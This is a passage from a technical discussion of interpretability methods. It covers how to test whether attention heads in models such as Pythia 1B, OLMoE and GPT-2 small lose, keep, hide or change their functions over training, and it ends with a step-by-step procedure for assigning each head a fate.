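The last column makes no assumption about the distribution. The normal assumption is doubtful here, since removing one random set of heads raised Pythia 1B's accuracy from 4% to 36%. An ordinary head is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 results, so the probability that removing it does the most harm is 1/(n + 1). Even with the ten draws that Xu used for four other tasks, that probability is 9%. Four to eight draws can reasonably support a claim about a very large effect, such as that of L6·H1 in OLMoE, but not about a modest one.

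An ablation of a single head also has few possible controls. A layer of Pythia 1B has only seven other heads, so a researcher may as well ablate all seven and report the full ranking.

Retirement requires evidence that an effect is small, which a non-significant z-score doesn't provide. In OLMoE, removing a random head from L3·H15's layer lowered accuracy by 0.48 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48. With eight draws, removing a head from that layer would have to lower accuracy by more than

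0.48 + 2.01 × 0.48 ≈ 1.4 points

to count as significant. But the finished model gets only 4.8% of the sequences right. A head responsible for a quarter of those correct answers could pass for a random one. With four draws the limit rises to about 1.7 points, more than a third of the model's accuracy.

It is better to decide in advance how large a drop in the model's performance would matter, such as a tenth. If the whole confidence interval for the head's effect lies below that threshold, it is reasonable to conclude that the head has lost its function. If the interval includes both zero and drops large enough to matter, the result is inconclusive.

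### Accuracy and ghost heads

Drops in accuracy are hard to compare between checkpoints at which the model performs differently. A drop of three percentage points is a loss of 60% of the correct answers if accuracy was 5%, but 6% if it was 50%. Removing OLMoE's three decaying induction heads lowered accuracy by 10.3 points at formation and by 4.0 at the end, and those 4.0 points were 83% of the final accuracy. Xu doesn't report the accuracy at formation. If it was 20%, the heads accounted for 52% of it, and their share grew even though the drop in points shrank.

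Accuracy also measures only whether the right token ranks first. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a wrong answer 31%, and patching one head moves two percentage points from the wrong answer to the right one. The right answer now ranks first, so the head seems to have restored the behaviour completely, although patching it hardly changed the probabilities.

*Ghost Heads Across Training*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, follows OLMo-3-7B through pretraining, a later stage called mid-training, and reinforcement learning. For most components, the effect of patching on the top answer agrees with its effect on the full output distribution. The paper also reports "ghost heads", for which patching often restores the top answer but has almost no effect on the distribution.

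Ghost heads peak when the training objective changes and decline within each phase. During mid-training, the patching effects concentrate in a few heads on which both measures agree. The paper reports the same phenomenon in three model families. A researcher who scored only the top answer could therefore mistake the rise and fall of a ghost head for turnover, particularly when comparing checkpoints from different phases. The near tie in the example above is one way such a head could arise, but it may not explain those in OLMo-3-7B.

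Xu's ablations also score only the top answer. Reporting the change in the correct token's log-probability would show whether a drop in accuracy reflects a large effect or small changes that flipped many near ties.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove a head, later components may change their outputs in ways that make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda measure this self-repair by first calculating the head's direct effect. This is the amount its output adds to the right token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) without passing through other components. They then replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculate

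self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 directly, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when they remove it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They ran this test on every head in Pythia 1B, using a million tokens of its training data. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in six other models, including Llama 7B. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablation still tended to reveal important heads. The repair also varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

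Some self-repair comes from the normalisation step and involves no backup head. If S is the final vector's size before the ablation and S′ its size afterwards, then for a head in the last layer of a Pythia model

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. This drop is less than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average.

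Other self-repair comes from neurons that partly cancel the head's output. If a head adds x to the logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the neuron's response. The logit then falls by only 0.3x, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

Self-repair is less of a problem for L15·H7, the head in Pythia 1B that stopped being the top-scoring head for subject-verb agreement. No later head or neuron receives its output, so only the final normalisation can respond to its removal. Compensation by later heads therefore can't explain the fall in its score. In OLMoE, by contrast, twelve layers follow L3·H15 and could compensate for its removal.

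### Redundancy that looks like decay

A head can seem to decay even though it hasn't changed. Suppose head X raises the correct token's logit by 4 throughout training. Head Y, in a later layer, raises that logit only when X hasn't, and it gradually gets better at replacing X. The table shows how much the two heads together add to the logit.

| Heads removed | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
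| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| X | 0 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| X and Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X appears to go from 100% necessary to 5% necessary, although it performs the entire task in the intact model at every stage. Y appears unnecessary throughout.

Removing both heads shows that the behaviour still depends on the pair. To find out which head is responsible, one can remove X while holding Y's output at its value in the intact model. The logit contribution then falls to 0 at every stage, so X must still be supplying it.

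X is especially easy to misjudge if it has also moved to another step of the circuit. It would then fail the screen and have little effect when removed alone, so it would meet the definition of a retired head even though the model still uses it. Showing that a head has retired therefore requires removing it together with other heads as well as alone. Heads can also become less redundant as training continues, as the first-layer bracket heads in Pythia 1B did.

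*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a related case in a trained transformer. On a copying task, removing the second layer's attention did little harm. But on a corrupted input, restoring that layer's keys and values from a clean run recovered the right answer. The second layer could solve the task, but the first layer had already written the answer to the residual stream. A model trained on a more balanced mixture of tasks didn't have this redundancy.

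Activation patching can show that a component is able to carry the information, while ablation tests whether the model needs that component. The two methods can also disagree because removing a wrong signal doesn't supply the right one. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies prompts in which the example labels override the meaning of the question. In Pythia 1B, inserting the outputs of four heads from a control prompt closed 87.6% of the gap to normal behaviour. Zeroing heads that strongly promoted labels didn't correct the error, and it lowered accuracy on the control prompts.

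Patching results also depend on how researchers alter the input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared replacing tokens with adding random noise, using GPT-2 small on the task of continuing a range of years. The two methods selected mostly different heads, and only L7·H10 and L9·H1 were among the main heads for both. If a study of early training used noise and a study of late training used replaced tokens, the important heads would appear to change even if the model hadn't.

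### The thirty heads behind induction in GPT-2

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, provides evidence that testing heads one at a time can miss much of a circuit. He calculated from the weights how well each head's output lines up with what later heads read:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

The matrix W determines what the first head writes, the matrix R determines what the second head reads, and the bars denote the overall size of a matrix. A clustering algorithm used the strongest connections to divide the heads of GPT-2 small into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads.

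Wang then tested the model on blocks of 128 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the copy. To ablate a head, he replaced its output with the head's average output over ordinary text.

| Heads ablated | Share of the induction gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Whole community of 30 heads | 94.7% |
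| 30 random heads from the same layers (median of five sets) | 1.9% |

The other 25 heads have almost no effect individually, but removing them along with the induction heads eliminates another 34% of the gain. An early induction head that had since become one of the 25 would appear to have lost its function if it were tested alone. Wang reports that the community result holds in six models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia 2.8B.

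Wang describes the 25 additional heads as redundant. They could be spare induction heads, but they could also supply information that the five induction heads need, as previous-token heads do. Removing only the 25 would help distinguish these possibilities. If most of the gain remained, the 25 would probably be backups, whereas if it mostly disappeared, the five would depend on them.

The community contains about a fifth of the model's heads, so its importance doesn't show that every member takes part in induction. A better test for a particular head is to compare removing the other 29 with removing all 30. If removing the other 29 already destroys nearly all of the gain, this test can't show much either, and removing smaller groups would be better.

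### Dormant heads and varied text

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* uses a one-layer transformer with a single head to show how easily a dormant head can be mistaken for a retired one. The training text has a vocabulary of 64 tokens, three of which are "triggers". Each trigger is followed by a copy of the token before it. After any other token, the next token is drawn according to fixed probabilities.

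The trained head attends to the preceding token at triggers and to the first token everywhere else. Removing it makes the model's predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but doesn't affect its other predictions. If the test text contained no triggers, the head would appear to have lost its function.

The head's attention to the first token also kept growing after the model had almost perfected both parts of the task. Growing sink attention late in training therefore doesn't by itself show that a head is still losing a function.

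To rule out dormancy, researchers need text in which a rare function is likely to appear. If a head is active in a fraction f of texts, the probability that it is inactive in all of n independent samples is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it active at least once, researchers need about 300 samples if f is 1%, and about 3,000 if f is 0.1%. A random sample of web text may therefore be less useful than one chosen to include program code, tables, other languages and long repeated passages.

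Averaging over all tokens can hide a rare function even when the sample includes it. A head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit on 2% of tokens and nothing on the rest adds only 0.01 on average. Researchers can instead ablate the head at the positions where its output is largest.

Output size is also a better guide to inactivity than attention to the first token. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* compared 12 ways of choosing heads to zero in 14 models, while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, within 1% of the original. Choosing heads by their attention to the first token allowed 4.6% of them to be zeroed on average, compared with 12.2% for the best of the other measures, usually the size of a head's output relative to its layer. In the base OLMo-2 7B model, the figures were 0.4% and 8.3%.

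The selected heads could differ for every input, so these percentages don't mean that 12% of heads are permanently idle. Their location also varied by test. In an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2 7B, the heads that seemed inactive by the attention measure were mainly in later layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

### Evidence for a new function

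If a head has lost its old attention pattern but still affects the old behaviour, path patching can help show how. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes how to use it to test claims about which connections matter. Researchers run the model on an original and an altered input. They then pass the head's output from the altered run to a chosen later component, while every other component receives what it would have received in the original run. If the prediction changes, the chosen connection carries relevant information.

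A test of how L6·H1 helps with induction in OLMoE is still missing, and it would use this method. The method can also measure how much of a behaviour a proposed circuit explains. In one GPT-2 small example, treating only the paths through two heads as important recovered 72.8% of the loss, while allowing eight of the model's 144 heads recovered 98.0%.

Path tests need random controls too. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies prompts in which a hint causes a language model to change its answer. Patching three heads that read the hint reversed 17 of 76 changed answers. Patching three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10, but only 3 when the researchers held a later group of "writer" heads fixed. The random heads also acted mostly through the writers, so this path wasn't specific to the heads that read the hint.

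A second kind of control can show what information a head carries. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) inserts a head's output from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different tokens. If that output works as well as one from a matching prompt, the head must be carrying information about the rule rather than the particular tokens. The paper attributes an effect to the circuit only if the matching output does better than both this control and random heads.

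Patching only part of a head's output gives weaker evidence than patching all of it. *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* describes a patch along a single direction in a feed-forward layer that changed the model's prediction by activating a normally dormant pathway. Patching the whole layer had no such effect. So if patching one direction in a head's output changes the prediction, that doesn't show that the intact model uses that direction.

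Researchers can look for a repurposed head's new function by starting with the natural text on which ablating the head does the most harm. They then need to test the suspected function on fresh examples, because selecting the worst cases will always produce an apparent pattern. Testing many tasks creates a similar problem, since 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive even if the head has no new function.

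As with the function-vector heads, a head may seem to gain a function only because later layers have learned to use its output. Researchers could test this by inserting the head's early weights into the late model. If the new function survived, the head had probably changed little. If it disappeared, the head might have changed, or its early weights might not work with the late model's other components.

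### A procedure for assigning a fate

The following steps apply to a head that passed the screen early in training.

1. **Check the behaviour.** Before ablating anything, choose the test inputs, a continuous measure such as log-probability, and the smallest loss that would matter. If the model no longer has the behaviour, the change is forgetting. If performance at either checkpoint is too low to detect a loss of the chosen size, answer "undetermined".

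2. **Establish the early role.** Ablate the head at the early checkpoint, alone and together with other early heads. Use mean or resample ablation and as many matched controls as possible. If the effect is reliably too small to matter in all these tests, there was no role to lose. If the results allow both a negligible and an important effect, answer "undetermined".

3. **Ablate the head alone at the late checkpoint.** If this does clear harm and the head still has its old pattern, the head is persistent. If its pattern has changed, use path patching. An effect that runs through other heads in the circuit shows that the head moved to another step. If the route is unclear, the head still contributes, but its new step is undetermined.

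4. **Look for hidden contributions.** If removing the head alone has no clear effect, repeat the ablation while holding later components at their values in the intact model. If the behaviour now suffers, the head is still in use, and path patching can help to identify its step. Also remove the head together with likely substitutes and compare the result with removing only the substitutes. A head that matters only when they are missing is a backup. If any test still leaves room for an important contribution, answer "undetermined".

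5. **Test other text.** If the head performs its old function on other inputs, it is dormant on the original ones. If it has no measurable role in the behaviour on a large and varied sample, it is retired from that behaviour on the inputs tested. A backup can also count as retired, provided that the verdict mentions its backup role. If the sample is too small to reveal a rare function, answer "undetermined".

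6. **Look for a new function.** The head is repurposed if removing it harms a second behaviour on fresh examples now but did not do so earlier. If it already served both behaviours, it has gained nothing new. If no second behaviour turns up, any verdict of retirement stands, but whether the head has a new function is undetermined.

7. **Repeat the tests at neighbouring checkpoints.** If the verdict keeps changing, report the result for each checkpoint and leave the head's fate over the whole run undetermined.
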